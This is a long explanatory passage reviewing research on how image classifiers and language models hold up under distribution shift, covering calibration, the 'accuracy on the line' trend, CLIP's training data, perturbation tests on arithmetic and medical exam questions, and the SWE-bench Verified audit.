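Calibration got worse as the distortion increased. For a plain ImageNet classifier, the median gap between confidence and accuracy across the distorted test sets was 10 points, and a quarter of the sets had a gap of at least 16. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a model's confidence scores by a single factor chosen on held-out data. It worked well on ordinary photographs but only reduced the median gap on distorted ones to 7 points. The factor was chosen to fit ordinary photographs, and the method doesn't adjust it when the data change.

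Averaging the predictions of ten networks, trained from different random starting values, reduced the median gap to 3 points. Underspecification probably explains this, since the networks often disagree on distorted photographs and averaging conflicting answers gives a less confident prediction. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, so the method is practical for small models, but running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one.

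Averaging did not help everywhere. Ovadia and colleagues also trained models to predict clicks on advertisements, then randomly replaced some of the category codes in the data. The median gap was 9.7 points for the plain model, 10.0 for the ten-network average and 11.3 after temperature scaling, so the usual remedy widened the gap. In another test, models trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA also received sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

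### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues could closely predict a model's score on the new photographs from its score on the old ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how widely this holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. They used a probit scale, which spreads out scores close to 100% by converting each accuracy into a position on a bell curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

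On many datasets, the points fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the re-collected ImageNet photographs and 98.4% on the satellite images. Training a model for longer or on more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. The adaptation bound only limits how far the two accuracies can differ, so it gives no reason to expect a straight line.

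Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, which follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy is then (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which increases linearly with skill s. This is true of both test sets, so plotting the classifiers' accuracies on one set against those on the other gives a straight line on this scale. A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every score without changing the order of the classifiers.

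This assumes that all classifiers find the same images hard. The assumption fails if some of them depend on a shortcut that disappears in the new setting, because the images then become harder only for those classifiers. Something like this may explain the most important exception that Miller and colleagues found. On Camelyon17, models that were 95% accurate on tissue from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on tissue from the new hospital. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Randomly altering the training images reduced it substantially but did not eliminate it.

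The wildlife photographs were an intermediate case. The line explained 88% of the variation among networks pretrained on ImageNet but only 54% among those trained from scratch. Small details of a shift can also affect how well the line fits. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of small photographs, the line explained 44% of the variation. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, the line explained 93%. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can reverse the relation, so that models that score better on ordinary data do worse on shifted data.

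A buyer can therefore often expect the model with the better ordinary score to do better elsewhere too, though this is least dependable in the medical example. Knowing that a line exists is also not enough to predict how much accuracy a model will lose in a new setting, because somebody must first test several models on labelled data from that setting to draw the line.

Adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly to make a particular model misclassify them, are a separate problem. Recht and colleagues point out that models withstand random changes of the same kind much better, so these attacks reveal little about an ordinary change of hospital or camera. They also tested a model trained to resist one type of attack on their new set of small photographs. It fell almost exactly on the same line relating original to new accuracy as the other models, so the training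 gave no extra protection against this natural shift.

### Measuring robustness from the line

If better models usually do better on shifted data anyway, a high score there doesn't show that a model is unusually robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore subtracts the score that the line would lead one to expect:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(ordinary accuracy)

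Here β is the line fitted to standard models. For the re-collected ImageNet photographs, Recht and colleagues give a version in plain percentages, β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2. ResNet-152, a standard network, scores 78.3% on the original photographs, so its expected score on the new ones is 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%. Its actual score is 67.0%, which gives an effective robustness of 0.3 points, so it does about as well on the new photographs as a typical model with its original accuracy.

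A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. A model that scored 60% on the original photographs and 55% on the new ones would be 8.6 points above the line but would make many more mistakes on the new photographs than ResNet-152. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore also tests whether a change to a model raises its accuracy on shifted data. Few of the 204 models in the study passed both tests, and none did so by a large margin.

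### CLIP and its training data

Pretraining on other images sometimes moved networks off the line. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on satellite images did better in both old and new settings, but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, the pretrained networks followed a different line. They suggest that ImageNet may have taught the networks to cope with different viewpoints, which would help with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

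CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was a much larger departure. Its developers trained an image network and a text network together on a very large collection of captioned images from the web, so that each image would match its own caption better than other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and CLIP selects the one that matches best. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training on labelled examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that it reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75% in tests on seven datasets with natural shifts from ImageNet.

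CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so the cause of its gain in robustness was unclear. The experiments in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these differences separately. The researchers made a dataset called ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with text, so that they could train a model on ImageNet's images using CLIP's method. This model was not robust, as it should have been if learning from captions were what made CLIP robust. Switching the training data to YFCC, a broader collection of captioned photographs, changed robustness substantially. The researchers also ruled out the number of training images and CLIP's loss function as explanations, and concluded that nearly all the gain came from the choice of training images.

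*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that further training on ImageNet makes CLIP models less robust, though they remain more robust than models trained only on ImageNet. Adapting a pretrained model to local data may therefore remove some of the robustness it gained from broad pretraining.

CLIP's gain in robustness may come from training on images much like those in the tests. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that such overlap may account for part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts, and also finds that CLIP is not robust to artificial distortions or adversarial attacks. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the explanation more directly. The researchers removed every training image that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own images did, then retrained CLIP.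 The new model lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than models trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on unshifted data, so near-copies of the test images can't be the main explanation.

A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), instead removed all renditions, such as drawings and paintings of objects, from the training data. Several standard tests use renditions, which are new to a model trained only on ImageNet photographs but not to one trained on web images. The researchers estimate that renditions make up 8% to 14% of a random sample of the web images they used. They trained one CLIP model on about 57 million natural photographs and another on an equally large sample that still contained renditions. The model trained without renditions did much worse on them, at every training set size the researchers tried. Replacing some of the photographs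 with renditions had a large effect on performance.

The two results are compatible. Removing the closest matches to a test sketch of a dog still leaves thousands of other sketches in the training set, and CLIP can learn from those what sketches look like. When the training set has no sketches, CLIP has to recognize a sketched dog using only what it learned from photographs, and it does this badly. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new kinds of image therefore comes from having trained on images of those kinds.

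CLIP scores how well an image and a caption match, and doesn't generate anything. But like generative models, it learns from a vast and varied collection of web data, so its results are useful evidence about the effects of training on such data. They suggest that a generative model will also cope well with a shift if its training data contain many examples of the new kind of input, even if none is close to the particular case. They can't show whether a generative model will invent an object that isn't in the picture or give different answers when asked the same question twice.

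### Generative models on shifted images

Vision-language models take images and text as input and generate text. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, tested seven of them on ImageNet and several shifted versions of it. They gave each model a list of all the categories and a batch of images, and asked it to assign a category to each image. They also tested OpenCLIP H, an open version of CLIP. The last two columns below apply the line from Recht and colleagues to these results.

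| Model | Original photographs | Re-collected photographs | Expected from the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4% | 78.3% | 73.5% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 71.6% | 65.5% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 75.8% | 62.8% | 13.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 54.5% | 49.6% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.2% | 48.2% | 34.4% | 13.9 |

All seven generative models are above the line, by 4.9 to 13.9 points. Given the work on CLIP, one would expect this of models trained on broad data. OpenCLIP H's expected score is an extrapolation, because its ordinary score is slightly higher than any that Recht and colleagues used to fit the line.

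But some of the advantage could come from how the models were tested. Suppose a model would score 80% on the original photographs and 68.6% on the new ones, which is on the line, but loses a fifth of its correct answers on each test because it mishandles the long list of categories. It would then score 64% and 54.9%, which is 4 points above the line, although it is no better at recognising unfamiliar photographs. Such mistakes are plausible, because Ramachandran and colleagues found that o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, did better when it received fewer images at a time. Contamination is also possible, because both sets of photographs had been public for years. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher on the new photographs than on the originals, even though people found the new ones less clear, which also suggests that the scores in the table reflect something besides robustness.

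Llama 3.2 has the highest effective robustness in the table, but it classified fewer than half of the new photographs correctly, while ResNet-152 classified 67% correctly. On a standard set of distortions such as blur and noise, the seven generative models scored 15 to 22 points lower than usual, and OpenCLIP H scored 17 points lower. Ramachandran and colleagues describe the models as resilient, but a loss of that size would matter in most applications. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

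These tests use pictures of everyday objects, which are common on the web. Hospital slides, satellite images and photographs from automatic wildlife cameras are much rarer there, so broad training data may help less with them. Results for CLIP are consistent with this. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that a CLIP model without further training scored consistently low on wildlife camera photographs (iWildCam) and satellite images (FMoW), and that training it on labelled images from those datasets improved its scores substantially. A vision-language model trained on similar web data may have the same weakness, although CLIP's scores can't establish that it does.

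Generative training might also help by itself, without a huge dataset. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* using diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise from them. They trained a model from scratch on each dataset, giving it the correct label for each image. To classify a new image, they added several samples of noise to it, had the model remove each one given every possible label in turn, and chose the label with the smallest average error. To reconstruct the whole image, the model must learn what the tumour or building looks like, not just a shortcut that would be enough for an ordinary classifier.

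On tissue from Camelyon17's new hospital, the generative classifier was 90.8% accurate, compared with 78.3% for an ordinary classifier. On the satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 35.8% compared with 27.5%. But the generative classifier was also more accurate on unshifted data in both datasets, and on the satellite images it was no more robust than the trend among ordinary classifiers would predict from that accuracy. On Camelyon17 it may have exceeded the trend, but results vary so much between models that Li and colleagues are cautious about saying so. The clearest gains in effective robustness came on photographs of faces and on CivilComments. On CivilComments, the generative classifier, a small language model, raised accuracy for the worst group from 53.3% to 61.4% but lowered average accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%.

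It is unclear whether any of these findings apply to commercial vision-language models. When a doctor shows one a slide and asks whether it contains a tumour, the model generates an answer from the image. It doesn't compare how well each possible answer would explain the image, which is how Li and colleagues classified images.

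## Tests that reword or alter questions for language models

Researchers can test an image classifier on photographs from a hospital or camera that was not used in its training. Finding unfamiliar questions for a language model is harder, because outsiders rarely know what its training data contained. Perturbation tests partly solve this problem. Researchers alter a question while preserving what determines the answer, or at least the method of reaching it, and compare a model's answers to the two versions. Because this compares each model with itself, the result depends less on how much the model knows.

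### An altered arithmetic problem

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated this method for school arithmetic. One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 word problems. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. A language model turns the problem into a formula,

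total = a + a/d

where a is the number sold in April, and d is 2 because of the word "half". With a = 48, the formula gives 48 + 24 = 72. This matches the published answer, so the software accepts the formula.

The language model then proposes new values, such as a = 30 and d = 5. The values have to make sense in the story. With a = 31, Natalia would have sold 6.2 clips in May. Ordinary code calculates the new answer, 30 + 6 = 36, and edits the text, replacing 48 with 30 and "half as many" with "a fifth as many". The second replacement is easy to get wrong. If the new text had Natalia selling 5 clips in May, the right answer would be 35, but the test would mark it wrong.

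Anyone who can solve the original problem can almost certainly solve the new one, so a model that reliably solves only the original is brittle. To summarise results over many questions, let A be a model's accuracy on the original versions, L the share of its right answers that it loses after the alteration, and G the share of its wrong answers that become right. Then

new accuracy = A(1 − L) + (1 − A)G

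Some studies report the change in accuracy and others report L, the share of right answers that become wrong. Either can mislead. L can be high even when the questions stay the same. For example, if a model randomly gets each question right on 90% of attempts and researchers ask it every question twice in the same words, it will lose 10% of its right answers and correct 90% of its wrong ones, so L will be 10%. Accuracy can stay the same even when an alteration overturns many right answers, if it also corrects just as many wrong ones.

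### Mathematics

Researchers at Apple made this kind of test well known with *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. Models' scores varied from one set of versions to the next and were usually lower than on the original problems. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (*None of the Others*, 2025) note that adding irrelevant details to the problems lowered accuracy even more than changing the numbers. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones are much better at mathematics.

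Barker and colleagues tested three more recent models. They gave each model 2,000 original GSM8K problems, then altered only the 1,885 that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had solved. Of the altered versions, 732 passed their checks.

| Model | All original problems | Originals that GPT-OSS solved | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 100% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 82–88% | 80.6% |
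| Gemma 4 (31B) | 81.4% | 80–86% | 74.2% |

Barker and colleagues measure every model's drop from 100%, which gives 12 points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma 4. But only GPT-OSS had solved the original versions of all 732 problems, so the other two models' drops aren't measured from their own original scores. The ranges in the table correct for this. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 originals. GPT-OSS failed 115 of the 2,000, so Gemma 4 must have solved between 1,512 and 1,627 of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 problems are typical of those 1,885, Gemma 4 lost about 6 to 12 points and DeepSeek-R1 about 1 to 7. The 12-point drop for GPT-OSS is probably too large as well, since it may have solved some of the originals by luck and would not have scored 100% on a second attempt.

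On two collections of simpler problems, the three models solved between 96.6% and 100% of the altered versions. Changing the numbers alone therefore lowers accuracy little, and the losses are concentrated in GSM8K's longer and wordier problems. Those problems are also the hardest to alter correctly. Only 39% of the GSM8K problems passed the mostly automatic checks, compared with 94% and 96% in the simpler collections. Any faulty problems that passed would have lowered the GSM8K scores most. Replies that were cut off or that the scoring software could not read may also have counted as mistakes. The models are probably still somewhat brittle, but less so than the headline figures suggest. Comparing three models of such different sizes can't show whether newer ones are steadier, though Gemma 4, the only one from 2026, had the lowest score.

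In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 problem templates based on GSM8K and lengthened each by one to six clauses. One original problem has 6 boxes of 8 orange crayons, 7 boxes of 5 blue ones and a box of 11 red ones, for a total of 94 crayons. An extra clause adds 4 boxes of 6 green crayons, which brings the total to 118. All ten open models they tested became less accurate as the number of clauses grew. Some mistakes were addition errors, but in others the model counted a term twice or left one out.

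A drop in accuracy on longer problems is weaker evidence of brittleness than a drop when only the numbers change, because longer problems are also harder. A model that carries out each step correctly 98% of the time will solve 94% of three-step problems and 83% of nine-step problems. Its accuracy falls even though it is just as reliable at each step, and the same would happen to a person.

Zhao and colleagues have other evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. They trained small networks of the same general type as language models to sort lists of four numbers. The networks sometimes assembled new numbers from pieces of the input numbers, so that 6589 and 6682 might come out as 6582 and 6689. Here, 6682 is the larger number because of its second digit, but 6589 has the larger last digit. On lists with this kind of conflict, 6.6% of outputs contained a mixed-up number, compared with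 3.6% on lists of the same length in which the larger number was also larger in both digits. The total error rate on ordinary lists was 1.7%. The networks seem to have learned several partial rules that interfere with one another. The double-counted crayons look somewhat similar, but Zhao and colleagues accept that the resemblance doesn't prove that large models fail for the same reason.

### Prompt format and conversations

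Other tests change how a problem is presented but not the problem itself. Sclar and colleagues (2024) varied features such as spacing, separators and capital letters in prompts containing a few solved examples, and found that one Llama 2 model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. Such changes should not matter, so this is brittleness in the strict sense. However, Llama 2 is from 2023, and the figure is the worst case among many formats and tasks.

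Rewording a question can also improve a model's accuracy. Barker and colleagues cite work in which small changes of phrasing shifted accuracy by anything from −42% to +35%. They also cite a finding that reordering the answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, moved models by up to eight places in a ranking. A change in rank that large may reflect only a tiny change in accuracy if the models had nearly equal scores.

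Some evidence suggests that recent models are still sensitive to the form of a request. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models three sets of medical questions and asked for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, asking for reasoning helped 12 of the 17 models. But GPT-5.2, the newest of the 17, lost 11.5 points on MedQA and 10 and 13 points on the other two sets. A hospital that tests a model with one form of prompt and deploys it with another can't assume that the test score still applies.

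In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a mathematics problem into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received complete instructions at the start. When the researchers supplied all the pieces in a single message, the models did nearly as well as with the original instructions, so the rewording was not the main cause. The models often attempted a full answer too early and then kept relying on the assumptions they had made.

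Most of the loss was in consistency. A model's best conversations were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between its best and worst conversations more than doubled. The reasoning models in the test, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, lost about as much as the others. Instructions that arrive in pieces can also mislead people, though a person would more often ask for the missing details before starting. It therefore helps users to collect everything they have said into one message and start a new conversation. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the loss in current ones is uncertain.

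### Replacing the correct option

Templates work well for arithmetic but not for law or medicine. Sánchez Salido and colleagues use an alteration that suits almost any multiple-choice question. They replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct option. To answer correctly, a model has to reject every other option and can no longer rely on associating the question with the words of the old answer.

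The study tested 16 models on English and Spanish versions of MMLU and of a set of Spanish university-entrance questions that had never been public. The relative drop in accuracy, measured as a share of the original score, ranged from 10% to 92.5%. For example, a fall from 80% to 40% is a relative drop of 50%. The results for five of the models on MMLU in English are below.

| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Relative drop |
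|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

The two reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the two smallest drops in score on three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, MMLU in Spanish, o3-mini again had the smallest drop, but DeepSeek-R1 dropped more than GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Newer OpenAI models also dropped less than older ones, though even o3-mini lost more than a quarter of its score on MMLU in English.

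Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models rely heavily on memorised material. Contamination can explain only part of the drops, which averaged 57% on MMLU, a widely available online benchmark, but still 50% on the private questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so ignorance can't fully explain the drops either. The model seems to have avoided the new option, "none of the others". That option is usually wrong in real exams, so avoiding it is a shortcut that fails here.

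The altered questions are probably harder for people too. A student who recognises the right answer can ignore the other options, but to choose "none of the other answers" she must be sure that all of them are wrong. If she judges each option correctly 90% of the time, and her errors are independent, she will reject all three wrong options only 73% of the time. The extra difficulty could therefore explain a drop of 10% or 20%, but not a score far below chance.

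Bedi and colleagues (2025) applied the same alteration to MedQA and kept 68 of the altered questions after a clinician checked them. Accuracy fell by about 9 points for DeepSeek-R1 and by 38 for Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta that was not trained to reason at length. With 68 questions, the margin of error on a single score is more than ten points either way, so the study can distinguish these two models but not models with similar results.

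Guo and colleagues later used a similar option, "None of the Above", in difficult clinical cases published by JAMA, a medical journal. When it replaced the correct diagnosis or treatment and three wrong options remained, GPT-4o chose it in about 30% of cases and GPT-5.2 in about 50%. GPT-5.2 did clearly better, but it still chose a wrong option in about half the cases. In several families of models, larger models had a wider gap between how often they found the right answer when it was present and how often they rejected the other options when it was absent.

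The wording of the fourth option also mattered. When the researchers labelled it "I don't know" instead, GPT-5.2 chose it in only 25% of cases, and when they labelled it "I need assistance", in 20%. Relabelling it raised the share of wrong choices from about half to about three quarters, even though the case and the wrong options stayed the same. A doctor who had ruled out all three options might also hesitate to say "I don't know", but it is hard to see why a careful doctor would become more willing to pick a wrong treatment. The result fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that ordinary grading teaches models to guess.

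### Removing the options altogether

Patients and doctors seldom give a chatbot four options to choose from. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) removed the options from 2,576 medical exam questions and had twelve models write their own answers. Another language model checked each answer against the official one. An independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 of these judgments, so grading errors probably had little effect on the results.

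Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, a loss of 31.3 points before rounding, and every model lost between 24 and 40 points. A small part of the drop occurred because guessing is harder without answer options. A model that knew the answers to 76.4% of the questions and guessed the rest among four options would score 82.3%. Without the options, its score would fall by about 6 points, so harder guessing does not explain the other 25 points.

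Models may score lower without the answer options because they can recognise right answers that they can't produce, as people often do. Removing the options may also change what the questions mean. Many exam questions ask which of the listed tests or treatments is best, and without the list a good doctor may name a reasonable treatment that the examiners did not include. Human scores on the altered questions could help to separate these explanations, but they are rare. The ones that Nananukul and Kejriwal cite, such as 87% for experts on MedQA, are for the ordinary multiple-choice format. The lower scores therefore show that exam results don't reliably predict performance on open questions, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to a weakness peculiar to language models.

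The strongest new models lost somewhat less accuracy than average. The study's figures for cost per correct answer imply that GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, fell from about 90% to 66%. Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also from 2026, each lost about 29 points. Two versions of MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training made these models more dependent on the answer options. Both score well for their size on the multiple-choice version, so a hospital choosing a small model by exam score might well pick one of them.

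The researchers also showed each model only the options and asked it to reconstruct the question, which the best models managed for about a quarter of the questions. Models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, by 7.4 points when they answered with the options and 14.5 points when they answered without them. The models may remember these questions from training, or the questions may be easy both to infer and to answer.

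### Adding options

Guo and colleagues also tested how the number of wrong options affects accuracy. They began with the correct answer and one wrong option, then added a second and a third wrong option. Accuracy fell at each step for all 17 models. They conclude that adding plausible alternatives increasingly misleads the models.

Much of this decline would happen to anyone who guesses. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. With m options, its accuracy is

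k + (1 − k)/m

If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, going from two answer options to three lowers its accuracy by (1 − k)/6, and going from three to four lowers it by (1 − k)/12. The second loss is half the first, whatever k is. On MedQA, the version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters lost 14 points and then 7, and the version with 72 billion lost 7 and then 4. These results are almost exactly what guessing would produce, and the larger model lost less because it had fewer answers to guess.

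The JAMA cases fit less well. Adding a second and then a third wrong option lowered the small model's score by 14 and then 7.4 points, close to the pattern for guessing. The large model lost 10 and then 7.1 points, and its second loss is about 2 points more than guessing would explain. The third wrong option may have been more tempting than the second, or the model may have become less able to pick out an answer it would otherwise have found. Guo and colleagues found that each added option usually lowers a larger model's score by less, so larger models are steadier on this test, mainly because they know more.

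### Adding false claims

A model used in a clinic will read notes, web pages and messages from patients, some of which contain errors. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) simulates this by adding false claims to medical questions. The set has 10,932 questions, and each claim supports a wrong option. In one example, a model chose the right treatment for melanoma, a skin cancer, but chose the wrong one when the question included a made-up rule attributed to an authority.

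The study tested 11 configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Adding one false claim reduced mean accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, had the highest original score but fell from 83.5% to 29.9%, losing 65% of its right answers. GPT-5.4 began at 81.3% and lost 36.1% of its right answers, so it must still have scored at least 52%. Most of the lost answers changed to the option that the claim supported, which shows that the models were accepting the claim and not merely confused by extra text.

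The models did much better when they also saw the other side. In a second version of the test, each question came with a true statement supporting the correct option as well as a false one for every wrong option. Mean accuracy was then 70.5%, almost the same as with no added claims. But the models still lost 18.7% of their right answers on average. Putting these averages into the earlier formula gives

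70.5% ≈ 71.1% × (1 − 0.187) + 28.9% × G

so G is about 44%. In other words, the added statements took away about 13 points and gave back about 13 on questions that the models had previously got wrong. The strongest commercial models lost fewer than 10% of their right answers in this version, while the worst of the open models lost 52%.

Some of the claims may have changed the right answer. Clinicians, medical students and clinical researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged the original answer still correct in 84.3% of 89 review tasks. That is too low for a test meant to preserve the answer, but faulty questions can't explain most of the effect. With only 89 tasks, the true share of faulty questions might be as high as 24%, whereas one false claim overturned 51.5% of right answers on average. Even if the models had changed their answer on every faulty question, more than half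 of the overturned answers would have been on sound questions.

It is less clear that accepting the claim is a mistake. A junior doctor who reads that the hospital's guideline forbids a drug will often comply, even if she remembers being taught otherwise, because guidelines change and she has reason to trust them. The source of a claim did affect the models' answers. Claims attributed to an authority overturned 69.5% of right answers, while claims attributed to the patient overturned only 18.5%. But false statements with no source overturned 65.2%, nearly as many as those with an official source. Deference to authority doesn't explain that, and a careful doctor would ask where such a statement came from.

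Warning models in the prompt that the added context might be false reduced the share of right answers that were overturned by 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models that received the warning. Letting models search the web helped more. On a set of very difficult questions, search reduced the share for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 81.5% to 16.1%. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share was still 40.7% with the same tools. A system that checks its sources may therefore be much safer than the same model relying on a single document, provided the model is capable enough to evaluate what it finds.

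All the commercial models in this test are from 2026, so it can't show whether they are steadier than their predecessors. It does show that a model with a better exam score isn't necessarily steadier. Zhou and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings by the share of right answers that one false claim overturned. With more reasoning, this share fell slightly in GPT-5.4, from 39.6% to 36.1%, and in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 42.6% to 39.9%. It rose in Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 61.7% to 65.0%, and in Flash-Lite, from 37.5% to 54.0%, although Flash-Lite's accuracy on the unaltered questions improved by almost 7 points. By contrast, reasoning models did best when researchers replaced the correct option. Careful reasoning helps a model reject wrong options one by one, but it may also help it apply a false rule consistently.

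### Adding details about the patient

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added information that should usually be irrelevant. They placed a short description of a patient as a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman before each of 150 MedQA questions. The answer differed from the one given without a description in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons across six models. MedGemma 27B changed its answer least often, in 16.0% of its comparisons.

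These figures probably overstate the effect of race and sex. The software added the description to every question, including questions about statistics and cases involving newborn babies, and it gave the patient's age as 45 if the question did not open with one. A case about a newborn that begins with a 45-year-old man contradicts itself, and a model may reasonably answer it differently. Some answers would also have changed if the researchers had asked the same question again. Comparing the answers across the six descriptions would give a better estimate, because the added sentence would be equally odd in every version. Real patients may describe their symptoms badly, which alters a question in ways that none of these tests controls.

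A model that ignored every alteration would get a perfect score on a test of this kind, but it would be useless in a clinic. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues therefore also tested whether models could identify a change that should affect the answer. One question asks for the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a patient who weighs 50 kg. The answer is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. When asked to change the question so that the correct answer would be 3,000 units, MedGemma 27B doubled the patient's weight, and it then answered the new question correctly.

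Only 228 of 900 such attempts (25.3%) succeeded. MedGemma 27B succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, although it answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly. The most revealing failures were changes that did not affect the model's answer. For example, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman to try to change the most specific finding, then gave the same answer as before. But some of the tasks may have had no good solution, because the researchers used the first alternative option as the target, and a small, realistic change will not always make that option correct. GPT-4o mini judged whether the change was plausible in 837 of the 900 attempts, and MedGemma 27B judged the other 63. Both were among the six models tested, so GPT-4o mini must have judged many of its own attempts, and no clinician checked the verdicts.

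## Tests of language models on unseen material

Altering a published question leaves most of it in place, so a model that met the original in training may still have an advantage. Suppose a model met a share s of a test's questions in training and answers a fraction r of those correctly, but only a fraction a of questions that are new to it. Then

score = sr + (1 − s)a

If a model has already seen 30% of an exam's questions, and answers 95% of those and 60% of the others correctly, it scores 70.5%. A model that had seen none of the questions and could answer 70.5% of new ones would get the same score, but it would do 10.5 points better on next year's exam if those questions were new to both models. Outsiders usually know neither the share of questions a model has seen nor its accuracy on them, so they can't calculate its accuracy on new questions from its score.

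To measure directly how well a language model handles unseen material, researchers need questions that were not in its training data. The five main ways of getting such questions each have a drawback.

- They can write a fresh copy of an old test by the original method, but the copy may be harder, as the second ImageNet test set probably was.
- They can use questions written after the model's training data ends. Difficulty may change from year to year, and the questions lose their value once developers train a new model on them.
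- They can keep the tasks private. Outsiders then can't check them for mistakes, and each test of a commercial model sends the tasks to its developer's servers.
- They can use a language that is rare on the web, although the model may know the same facts from English.
- They can invent an environment with its own rules, which may have little in common with the work people want done.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

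SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Its problems are bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects that programmers have since resolved. The model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. The resulting code must pass two sets of tests that the model is not shown. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

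OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

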